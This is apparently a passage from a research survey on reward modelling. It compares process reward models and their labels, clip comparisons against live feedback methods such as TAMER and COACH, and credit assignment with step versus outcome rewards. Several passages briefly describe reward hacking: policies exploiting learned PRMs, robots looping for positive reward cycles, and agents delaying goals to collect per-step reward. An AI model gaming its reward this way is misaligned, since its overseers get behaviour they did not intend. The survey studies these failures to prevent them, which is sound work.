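$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

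This average lies between the soft and hard estimates. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 30% of continuations are right. The soft estimate is then 0.3, and the hard one approaches 1 with enough continuations. The formula gives 0.42 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.94 when $\beta$ is 0.05, as in the experiments. But the $r$ in the proof is the trained model's own reward, and the equation holds for any pair of models, so the proof shows only that the step scores are consistent with the model's overall score, not that either is correct.

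In tests of choosing among solutions, implicit rewards did better than a reproduction of Math-Shepherd with a fraction of the compute, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further gain. Implicit rewards did less well at locating errors. Zhang and colleagues tested two published PRMs of this kind, which scored only 31.2 and 31.3 on PROCESSBENCH. According to Yang and colleagues, implicit rewards have an advantage in reinforcement learning because developers can keep updating them on the policy's new solutions, as in the PRIME method.

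*FreePRM* (2025) uses outcome labels more crudely, marking every step of a solution as correct if the final answer is right and incorrect if it is wrong. It then lets the PRM assign some probability to a third, uncertain state.

### Judges that reason before scoring

*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge that writes an analysis of a step before giving a verdict, whereas most PRMs output a score immediately. The training uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever the verdict matches a rollout label.

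Xiong and colleagues also changed the labels to reflect progress, by comparing the success rates before and after each step. An ordinary hard label treats a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 5%, provided some continuation succeeds. With one version of the progress labels, the reasoning judge scored 61.9 on PROCESSBENCH, compared with 53.8 with hard labels. An ordinary classifier trained on the same progress labels scored 39.7.

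Much of the gain came from having the judge write an analysis before its verdict. With another version of the progress labels, the judge scored 60.5 with the analysis and 47.9 without it. A judge that can work through the algebra probably depends less on its labels than a classifier does.

| Study | Starting point | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels | 19.9 | 59.1 |
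| Xie and colleagues | PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels | 30.4 | 57.4 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Classifier trained on progress labels | 39.7 | 61.9 |

The studies used different models and data, so their final scores can't be used to rank the methods. All three scores are slightly above the 56.5 that the Qwen team got from PRM800K.

Other methods also work without final answers. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a language model check each solution repeatedly and combines the results into step labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) places a "correct" or "incorrect" mark after each step and measures the probability a language model assigns to those marks. It scores several solutions together and trains a PRM to find the most plausible error locations. The PRM located errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model judging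 each solution separately.

### Labels from formal checkers

A formal checker is a program that uses exact rules to test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. It checks the step itself, so its labels don't depend on what a model does next. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models write solutions in formal notation and used two checkers, Z3 and Isabelle, to label 40,000 steps. Half of the steps were wrong.

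For example, suppose the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A". A step that concludes B from the first and third premises is valid. If the next step concludes C from B and "A implies B", it is invalid because it cites the wrong premise, even though C is true. The checker detects this by looking for a case where the cited premises are true and the conclusion is false. A rollout-based estimate would probably be high for this step, since a model could easily continue from it to the right answer.

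Training on these labels also helped with mathematics in ordinary language. Kamoi and colleagues used PROCESSBENCH solutions to measure how often a PRM scored a correct step above an incorrect one. The training raised this figure from 75.9% to 85.8% for a Qwen model and from 67.4% to 77.3% for a Llama model. Gains in choosing among seven answers to mathematics problems were smaller, at 1.4 and 1.7 percentage points.

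Formal training can make a PRM too strict. One PRM lowered its score for a step to 0.68 because the step rounded 5.444… to 5.44, even though the rounding didn't affect the answer. Formal checkers also need formal text. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) took first-error labels from the Lean 4 compiler, which can't check ordinary prose.

### Where human labels still do better

Human labels are most clearly better than ordinary rollout or outcome labels for locating errors, especially on hard problems and in solutions that reach the right answer despite an error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* gives further evidence from a PRM trained on outcome labels and the human labels in a fifth of PRM800K. Removing the human labels barely changed its accuracy in choosing among solutions (74.2% against 74.4%) but lowered its F1 for locating errors from 65.8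 to 56.2.

Human step labels have no such clear advantage in reinforcement learning. In the same study, a policy trained with a PRM based only on human labels averaged 59.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 63.0% for training on final answers alone. With the PRM that combined both kinds of label, the average was 65.4%. Gadetsky and colleagues found that policies learned to exploit a PRM trained on human labels faster than the group's own unsupervised PRM, though they exploited both.

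A capable language model can now locate errors in mathematics better than a PRM trained on PRM800K. In the Qwen team's tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 on PROCESSBENCH when prompted to find the first error. But researchers still rely on human labels to measure this progress, because PROCESSBENCH uses experts' judgements.

Rollouts also require a final answer that a program can check. A model could continue the chatbot's explanation of the Moon's phases eight times after "about 35 days", but the continuations would have no final answer to check, so a person or another system would still have to identify the figure as wrong.

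## How do people rate an agent's behaviour, by clip or by action?

People can judge an agent by comparing short recordings of its behaviour, or by watching it live and reacting to single actions. A recording gives the rater time to think but shows only part of what happened. The agent receives live reactions immediately, but each one comes slightly after the action that prompted it, so the agent has to infer which action it was about.

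### Comparing two clips

Christiano and colleagues showed raters two clips side by side, each lasting 1.5 seconds for simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari games. The rater picked the better clip, called a tie, or clicked "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data. Answers took 3 to 5 seconds on average. The researchers collected 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

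To predict the rater's choice, the reward model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each clip's total reward:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\sum_t r(A_t)}}{e^{\sum_t r(A_t)} + e^{\sum_t r(B_t)}}$$

Here $r(A_t)$ is the reward for moment $t$ of clip A. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. So the predicted probability never goes above 95%.

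Raters were told to choose the clip "in which better things happen", to judge only what they saw, and to ignore how the agent got into its situation. If a game character was already dead when the clip began, raters were to treat the clip as average play. These rules fit the formula, which counts only what happens in the clip.

The method worked well on the robot tasks, where human comparisons were between half as efficient and just as efficient as error-free ones generated from the task's true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright. In the driving game Enduro, raters favoured any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score. But in Qbert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the agent never learned to finish the first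 level from human comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are too confusing to judge.

### The trade-off in clip length

Short clips narrow down which time steps could explain a rater's choice. The Atari clips had 25 time steps each, so a choice between two of them covers 50 steps. With 500-step clips, each choice would cover 1,000 steps, and training the reward model to pick out the ones that mattered would take many more comparisons.

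Very short clips waste the rater's time, however. Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed a while to understand what was going on, however short the clip, and that rating time grew in proportion to clip length only beyond a certain length. They chose roughly the shortest length at which it did. Suppose a rater takes 2 seconds to grasp the scene and then watches both clips at once. A pair of 1.5-second clips takes 3.5 seconds. Cutting the clips to half a second saves only one second per comparison, so the rater gets through less than half as much footage per minute.

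They also found that longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. A single frame can show a robot's posture but not whether it is rising or falling, and simulated robots trained on comparisons of single frames did considerably worse than those trained on the same number of clip comparisons.

Raters also make more mistakes when two clips look alike. In *S-EPOA* (2024), people watched pairs of clips and chose the one that better achieved a stated goal, such as running as fast as possible. They chose the better clip less often when the clips' true scores were closer. Short clips from the same agent are likely to be close in score. The problem can be worse when a program picks the most "informative" pairs. Christiano and colleagues picked pairs on which several reward models' predictions differed, and found that this method did worse than random selection on some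 tasks.

### When the payoff comes after the cut

A clip can also end before the most important event. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In clip A, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip stops before the crash. In clip B, the car is already about to crash but swerves away with only a scrape.

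Suppose a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −4. Nothing bad happens during clip A, so its rewards add up to 0, while clip B includes a scrape and its rewards add up to −1. The summed-reward formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer clip A. Most people would surely prefer clip B, because they can see that clip A ends just before a crash.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done. When actions have predictable results,

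$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(\text{end})\Big)$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that a perfect agent would collect from that situation onwards.

| | Clip A: heading for the wall | Clip B: scraping past it |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible total from the start | 0 | −1 |
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Best possible total from the end | −4 | 0 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

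Clip B has zero regret because a scrape was the best result still available. When the regrets are put into the same kind of formula, with lower regret being better, it predicts that 98% of people will prefer clip B. When luck plays a part, the full version of the model scores the decision instead of the outcome, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad move even in a clip where the ticket wins.

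Using the wrong formula affects what the agent learns. If raters choose clip B and the reward model is fitted as though they had added up rewards, it has to give something in clip B a higher reward than anything in clip A. It could end up rewarding the agent for scraping a wall. With more varied clips, it could instead penalise heading for a wall, which would usefully warn the agent before the crash. Christiano and colleagues noticed something similar. Their robots did slightly better with 1,400 comparisons generated from the true reward than with the true reward itself, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually led to success.

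Under the summed-reward formula, adding a constant to every step's reward also doesn't change the predicted preference between clips of equal length. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. A clip of it approaching the goal has the same total as an equally long clip of it walking away. A reward model that gives +1 per step instead of −1 makes the same predictions about these clips, but an agent that earns a point per step will avoid the goal for as long as it can, because reaching it ends the attempt. Making every attempt last equally long removes this problem, and Christiano and colleagues did this in their experiments.

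Knox and colleagues tested the two formulas on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. The participants had first played the game and learned what each event was worth in dollars. The average penalty for wrong predictions was 0.57 with regret and 0.62 with summed rewards, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means regret typically gave a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, and summed rewards about 54%, so regret did better but neither formula predicted individual choices well. Agents trained on the data played near-perfectly with either formula when there were about 180 preferences or more. With 18 to 91 preferences, regret succeeded more often.

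The regret model assumes raters can recognize the best possible play, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task. It is also harder to use, because the best possible total changes whenever the reward model does. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward remains appealing because it is simpler and so much research builds on it. Knox and colleagues suspect people can judge either outcomes or decisions, depending on their training and the interface. If so, telling raters to judge only what happens in the clip may have made the summed-reward formula more accurate for those who followed that instruction.

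### Experiments that vary the clip length

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume that raters add up the rewards they see and then guess how well the agent will do after the clip ends. Unlike in the regret model, the rater imagines the agent carrying on as it is, not playing perfectly. If the guess can be wrong by up to $\nu$ points, the error in estimating how good the agent is stays, with probability $1-\delta$, below

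$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

$L$ is the number of steps in a clip, and $N$ is the total number of steps the rater watches. The discount factor $\gamma < 1$ makes later rewards count for less. The first term grows with clip length because the same viewing time covers fewer clips. The second term shrinks because the guess is about a more distant future, which is discounted more heavily.

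For example, take $\gamma = 0.9$, $\nu = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$:

| Steps per clip | Error limit, 1,000 steps watched | Error limit, 10,000 steps watched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 35 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

With a budget of 1,000 steps, the best of these lengths is 20, and with 10,000 it is 35. Single actions do badly with either budget because the rating depends almost entirely on the rater's guess about the future.

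Assmus and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a simulated running robot with clips of 5 to 40 steps and six viewing budgets. The best length increased with the budget. But a program based on the true reward replaced the human rater and gave 50 answers for each pair of clips. The program didn't need time to understand a scene, so the experiment leaves out the main drawback that Christiano and colleagues found in short clips.

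Segment length also matters after people have finished rating. *PAWS* (2026) describes a model trained on 500 preferences between 64-step segments and then used to update the policy. Success fell steadily as the segments used for these updates shrank from 64 steps to 8. Updating on whole segments also matched an expert's ranking of behaviour more closely (a rank correlation of 0.22) than updating on single steps (0.05). Both correlations are low, but they suggest that a model can learn which stretches of behaviour are good without learning which step made them good.

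### Pressing a button while the agent acts

People can also give feedback on single actions as they happen. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). It works as a loop:

1. The agent acts while a person watches, and the person may press one key for "good" or another for "bad".
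2. A program divides the credit for each press among the agent's recent actions, to allow for the person's reaction time.
3. A model of the person's approval adjusts its predictions to fit the press. If there was no press, nothing changes, because the person may have stopped paying attention.
4. The agent takes whichever action the model expects the person to approve of most.

The agent looks only at immediate approval and doesn't plan ahead. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need to, because the person has already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing a key. In many tasks, the agent also doesn't need a separate method for exploring. If the person keeps disapproving of an action, its predicted approval eventually drops below that of another action, and the agent tries that one instead.

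One of their tasks was Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to label each action. Knox and Stone therefore assumed that a press refers to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. Suppose the car switches from pushing left to pushing right, and the trainer presses "good" 0.45 seconds later:

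| Time before the press | Action | Share of the credit | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 s | Push right | 0% | |
| 0.15–0.30 s | Push right | 25% | 0.2 |
| 0.30–0.45 s | Push right | 37.5% | 0.4 |
| 0.45–0.60 s | Push left | 37.5% | 0.0 |
| 0.60–0.75 s | Push left | 0% | |

The model predicts the value of the press by averaging the predicted approvals, weighted by credit, which gives 0.2. If "good" counts as 1, the error is 0.8, and the model raises its predictions for the three actions in proportion to their credit. The last push to the left gets as much credit as the first push to the right, although the trainer meant to praise the switch. Such mistakes should largely even out over many presses, because the trainer's reaction time varies and the trainer will also sometimes disapprove of pushing left at that point.

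Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents. On average, their agents did better in the first five attempts than a standard learning algorithm tuned to do well over 20 attempts, but the algorithm then caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

The other task was Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece per second and trainers could judge each placement separately. By the third game, agents trained by nine people cleared an average of 66 lines. Knox and Stone's own standard learning algorithm cleared about 30 after hundreds of games. People could get an agent to a decent level very quickly, but not to the level of the best automatic methods, which cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

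### Deep TAMER

The original TAMER used a simple linear model, which could not learn from raw images. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues replaced it with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. They pretrained the image-processing part of the network on random play. They also stored every press and reused it many times, so that the network could learn more from the roughly 1,000 presses in a session.

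Nine people each trained an agent to play a bowling game for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. Six of the agents outscored their trainers and the other three matched them, so the trainers didn't need to bowl well to recognize good bowling. Two standard algorithms that learned from the game's score made no progress in the same time. Warnell and colleagues tested only this game, in which a few well-timed actions decide each throw, so the result may not carry over to games that need constant control.

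The choice of delay mattered here too. Many trainers waited to see how many pins fell, so they pressed 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. Warnell and colleagues spread the credit from each press evenly over a window reaching back 4 seconds. A delay pattern that Knox and Stone had suggested did worse. It gave less than 1% of the credit to anything more than 2 seconds old. The longer window included the throw, but at about 20 time steps per second, it also divided the credit from each press among some 76 steps.

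People who wait for the pins to fall before rating a throw are also judging the outcome rather than the decision. They praise a lucky throw, much as the summed-reward formula gives a high score to a winning lottery ticket.

### Praise that depends on what the agent usually does

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people's approval of an action in a given situation can vary, whereas TAMER treats it as fixed. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares, and rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, it behaved passably for every group.

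| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average rating for the first step of round three |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Passable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The step was identical in all three groups. People praised it when it was an improvement and punished it when it wasn't.

This pattern resembles a quantity called the advantage, which compares an action with the agent's current policy $\pi$:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

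$Q^\pi$ is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acts as usual, $V^\pi$ is the total to expect if it acts as usual from the start, and the action's advantage is $Q^\pi - V^\pi$. Suppose three actions lead to total rewards of 1, 5 and 10. The middle action's advantage is about +4 when the agent nearly always takes the worst action, but about −5 once it nearly always takes the best one. The best action's advantage falls towards 0 as the agent takes it more often, which matches trainers' tendency to give less feedback over time.

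MacGlashan and colleagues built a method around this idea called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It has no model of the person's approval and changes the policy directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\alpha$ for the size of the update and $f$ for the feedback. A positive $f$ makes the action more likely, a negative $f$ makes it less likely, and the policy stays the same when the person gives no feedback.

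TAMER and COACH respond differently when a trainer gives less praise over time. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot for staying still with ten quick presses, totalling 10, and later gives the same action a single press. TAMER treats the 1 as a new example of how much the trainer approves of staying still, and lowers its prediction of that approval. If the prediction drops below the one for moving forward, the robot moves, even though the trainer has only ever praised it for staying still. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the action, so the single press would still make the robot more likely to stay still.

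To allow for reaction time, COACH credits feedback to what the agent did about 0.2 seconds earlier. It also gives some credit to older actions, and less the older they are. For ordinary presses on the robot, which acted every 33 milliseconds, this credit halved about every half second. For a special +4 press, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of behaviour at once.

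The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simpler ones with TAMER. To teach one of the two harder behaviours, the trainer first taught the robot to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave it +4 feedback. But one of the researchers did all the training, using techniques that COACH was built to support, and the paper describes the results without counting successes over repeated trials. The dog experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's habits, but the robot test is much weaker evidence about how well COACH works for ordinary users.

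*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to neural networks and found that a delay of just over a second, about five times the original setting, worked for its trainers. The delay therefore has to be set for each task and group of trainers. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proved that a version of COACH settles on a stable policy if the feedback exactly equals the advantage. People's ratings only roughly match the advantage.

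### How live feedback goes wrong

Live feedback can go badly wrong if the agent treats it as a score to maximise. Suppose a trainer gives a robot +1 for each step towards a door and −0.5 for each step back. Walking five steps to the door earns 5 points, and then the praise stops. Stepping forward and back earns half a point each time, so the robot reaches the same total after ten repetitions and can keep adding to it forever. MacGlashan and colleagues call such loops positive reward cycles and cite earlier studies in which they led to unintended behaviour.

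These loops are more likely when a trainer praises more readily than they criticize. TAMER avoids them by considering only immediate approval, so the robot always prefers a step towards the door. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a later variant, VI-TAMER, that adds up the approval it expects in future. This lets the agent plan but makes the loops possible again. In theory, COACH can handle some excess praise, because any amount added equally to every action cancels out on average. In practice, trainers respond to only some actions, so the excess may not cancel out well.

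Trainers' attention also fades. Most of the Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could get any better. Silence can mean that the trainer is satisfied, bored or looking elsewhere. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that COACH's account of tapering praise doesn't rule out fatigue. Both methods avoid misreading silence by learning nothing from it, so learning stops when the trainer leaves. Adding another source of reward can let it continue. For example, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes DQN-TAMER, which trains one agent on human feedback and another on the task's own reward, and takes a weighted average of their policies.

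Knox and Stone found that people can label single actions when several seconds separate them, but not when there are several actions per second. The robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained took about 30 actions per second. At that rate, a person who presses a feedback button is rating a short segment, and the program has to estimate where that segment starts and ends. Those boundaries would be known if the person rated a clip of the same length instead.

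### Recent work on live feedback

Recent methods mix live scores with comparisons. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds on GUIDE, a system in which a person continuously scores an agent and a model learns to imitate the scores, so that training can continue after the person leaves. GUIDE's results depended heavily on the trainer, and people who did better on certain cognitive tests trained much better agents. People's standards also drift. A trainer might give a manoeuvre a 7 in the first minute and a 5 in the tenth, after getting used to better play. *Pref-GUIDE* therefore converts the scores into preferences and compares only moments within a short time window, when the trainer was probably using the same standard. This suits the kind of rating that MacGlashan and colleagues observed, but it rules out comparisons between early and late behaviour.

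Other researchers want to collect feedback without button presses. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) argues that pressing buttons and labelling trajectories take mental effort and interrupt natural interaction, so they are unsuitable for fast, real-time use. It instead uses signals that people give off unintentionally. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* had earlier explored facial expressions within TAMER. Such signals take less effort to give, but a person may frown for reasons unrelated to the robot.

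Studies in this area still rarely use human raters. *CueLearner* (2025), which trains robots to navigate, used programs instead for most of its experiments because collecting enough human feedback would have been impractical. It used people's feedback only in a final test on a real robot. Programs don't get tired or change their standards unless a researcher builds that in, so simulated tests can miss the main weaknesses of live feedback.

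The original methods also remain a separate branch of the field. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER and Deep TAMER as methods that replace the task's reward, and COACH as one that guides the policy directly. It stresses that human feedback differs from an ordinary reward.

Agents built on language models work slowly enough for people to follow, so reaction time hardly matters. A coding assistant may take minutes over a request, and the engineers in the Qwen Team's study reacted to each response in ordinary words. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) reports that feedback during a task lets an agent adapt immediately, but the system has to notify the person in time and respond quickly. Judging these agents' actions is harder than judging a robot's, because a person can see at a glance that a robot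 has turned the wrong way but may have to read a lot of code to tell whether an edit was a mistake.

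## Does finer feedback make credit assignment easier?

Separate rewards for the parts of an output should make credit assignment easier, because a single reward for the whole doesn't show which parts contributed to it. But the parts of a text or trajectory also affect each other, and comparing total rewards across many outputs can reveal a good deal about which parts matter.

### Noise from the rest of the output

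Suppose a policy writes a report in $T$ segments, and segment $t$ is worth $r_t$. If the learner receives only the total, the update for segment $t$ is

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\Big(r_t + \sum_{k \neq t} r_k\Big)$$

The first factor is the change to the policy's parameters that makes the segment more likely. The bracketed term sets the size of that change and whether it is applied or reversed. Each reward is measured relative to the average, so a positive number means better than usual. If the third of ten paragraphs is 1 point better than usual and the other nine together are 4 points worse, the bracketed term is −3, and the update makes the good paragraph less likely along with the other nine.

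Such mistakes average out over many reports. How many reports that takes depends on the variance of the total. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, split it into the variance of each segment's reward and the covariance of each pair:

$$\text{Var}(R) = \sum_t \text{Var}(r_t) + 2\sum_{i<j} \text{Cov}(r_i, r_j)$$

If every reward has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, this comes to $T\sigma^2\,(1 + (T-1)\rho)$. For ten segments:

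| Correlation between segments | Variance of the total | Correlation of the total with one segment's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $10\sigma^2$ | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | $37\sigma^2$ | 0.61 |
| 1 (they move together) | $100\sigma^2$ | 1 |

If the segments are independent, nine tenths of the variance comes from the other segments, so the learner needs roughly ten times as many reports to estimate a segment's update as precisely as it could from separate rewards.

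In the bottom row, all ten segments' rewards move together, so the total is ten times each segment's own reward. Xu and colleagues treat this as the worst case because the variance grows with the square of the number of segments. But they train with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. This cancels the factor of ten, so each segment gets exactly the credit it would have received separately. Segment rewards therefore help most when quality varies independently between segments, as in a good report with one false sentence.

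### Earlier and later segments

Xu and colleagues describe the rewards of all other segments as interference. This is correct for earlier segments, because their rewards are already settled when the policy starts on segment $t$. Those rewards only add noise to the update for segment $t$, and an algorithm can drop them without changing what the policy learns on average. The PPO method that Wu and colleagues used already does this by counting rewards only from the current token onwards. With ten independent segments, the first segment's update then includes ten rewards and the last includes one, so the average variance falls from $10\sigma^2$ to $5.5\sigma^2$.

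A segment can affect the rewards that later segments earn. Suppose a policy can open a report in two ways. Opening A covers the whole subject and scores 4, but the next section can only repeat it and scores 2. Opening B introduces the subject and scores 3, and the next section scores 4.5. B has the higher total, 7.5 to 6, but a policy that learns only from each section's own score will choose A.

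Purely local rewards reduce the variance to $\sigma^2$, but they allow this kind of mistake. Xu and colleagues try to account for connections between sections by scoring each one for coherence with the text before it. In the example, this would lower the score of the repetitive second section, but the opening that caused the repetition would keep its 4 points.

### Inferring step rewards from totals

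Total scores can reveal the value of single steps if the same steps occur in different combinations. Suppose an agent begins with action A or B, reaches the same situation either way, and ends with action C or D. In the recorded runs, A then C earned 5 points, A then D earned 3, and B then C earned 6. So D is 2 points worse than C, and B then D should earn 4, although the agent hasn't tried it.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) generalize this idea in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They study offline learning, where the learner has a fixed set of recorded trajectories and can't collect more. Their method fits a reward for each step so that the sums match the recorded totals, then gives those rewards to any algorithm that needs step labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in estimating how good a policy $\pi$ is stays below a constant times

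$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions considered. The coverage number $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio of how often $\pi$ takes an action in a given situation to how often that action and situation occur together in the recorded data. Four times as much data halves the error bound. Doubling the trajectory length multiplies the bound by 2.8, which takes eight times as much data to offset. Learning from step labels depends on coverage in the same way, so learning from outcome labels is harder by at most some power of the length.

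This result is strong because it requires the data to cover only single steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a choice between left and right, and the recorded agent chose at random. A policy that always goes left takes that action at each step twice as often as the recorded agent did, so $C(\pi)$ is 2. It produces its complete trajectory 1,024 times as often, and earlier analyses often depended on that larger ratio.

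Most of this advantage disappears when a language model writes text token by token, because the situation includes everything written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues point out that coverage of steps then essentially becomes coverage of whole trajectories. In the ten-step example, $C(\pi)$ would rise from 2 to 1,024. The guarantee is therefore more useful for a robot that returns to the same positions than for a language model writing a long report.

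Jia and colleagues also extend the result to preferences between two trajectories under the Bradley–Terry model. The error bound still depends on length and coverage in the same way, but it also grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. When one output is far better than another, people nearly always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

### Rewarding progress instead of the chance of success

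Jia and colleagues also examine rollout estimates, and prove that rewarding a model with the sum of its success rates at each step can teach the wrong behaviour, while using the sum of advantages (the change in the expected result at each step) does not.

For example, an agent can answer a question from a summary, which works 60% of the time, or from the raw data, which always works if the agent reads it correctly. The current policy uses the summary and would misread the raw data every time.

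| | Use the summary | Read the raw data properly |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate after choosing the source | 0.6 | 0 |
| Success rate after reading it | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sum of success rates | 1.2 | 1 |
| Changes from the starting rate of 0.6 | 0, then 0 | −0.6, then +1 |
| Sum of changes | 0 | +0.4 |

The sum of success rates favours the summary because it counts the chance of success at every step, including steps where the estimate is low only because the current policy would fail to use the opportunity. The changes in success rate, or advantages, add up to the true improvement over the current policy, so they favour the raw data. This holds for the advantages of any policy, good or bad, if the estimates are accurate. The progress labels that Xiong and colleagues used to train their reasoning judge are close to advantages.

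### Tasks where totals hide the answer

An agent that learns online determines its own training data by choosing its actions. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns from outcomes almost as efficiently as a comparable method learns from step rewards. It is less efficient by about one factor of the trajectory length. The task must have low coverability, meaning that a single mixture of experience could cover everything the candidate policies might do.

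The algorithm has to estimate step rewards and plan ahead at the same time. Chen and colleagues show that an agent that first settles on step rewards can get stuck. In their example, the first step earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for action A and 0.19 for action B. A wrong estimate puts the first step at 0 and the second at 0.38 for A and 0.39 for B. An agent that has tried only B has always received a total of 0.39, which fits both the true rewards and the wrong estimate. If it adopts the wrong estimate, it expects a total of 0.38 from A and never tries it, although A would earn 0.40, so it loses 0.01 in every episode. If the agent saw the reward for each step, it would receive 0.20 after its first move and reject the wrong estimate.

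Chen and colleagues also construct a task in which step rewards are exponentially better. The agent has to guess a hidden direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, and each guess leads to two rewards:

| Guess | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the hidden direction | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Partly right (similarity 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Exactly right | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

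From the individual rewards, the agent can judge how close its guess is. The two rewards cancel out when added together, so every wrong guess gets the same total and the agent has to try guesses one by one. The number of possible guesses grows exponentially with $d$, whereas with step rewards the number of attempts needed grows only with about $d^2$. The task has just two steps, so its length doesn't explain this gap. Real feedback is unlikely to cancel out so exactly, and the example mainly shows that no general guarantee is possible.

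### When one bad step spoils the result

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies offline learning when the total reward is a sum of step rewards. It finds that the number of trajectories needed with outcome labels grows as $H^4$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the task. The known minimum for step labels grows as $H^3$. All else being equal, a task twice as long therefore needs 16 times as many trajectories with outcome labels and at least 8 times as many with step labels.

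Learning without step labels can require far more runs if the result is good only when every step succeeds. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong action, and the data comes from an agent that chose at random. About one run in a million succeeds, and a failed run shows only that at least one of its 20 actions was wrong. Ren and Xie prove that the number of runs a learner needs can double with every added step, and their bound for 20 steps is about 262,000 runs. With step labels, a few runs would reveal the right action at almost every step.

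A proof is like this task because one invalid step can ruin it. But a policy that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake in 36% of runs, so its outcomes contain plenty of information. This helps explain why outcome rewards worked for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which could already solve some competition problems when its training began.

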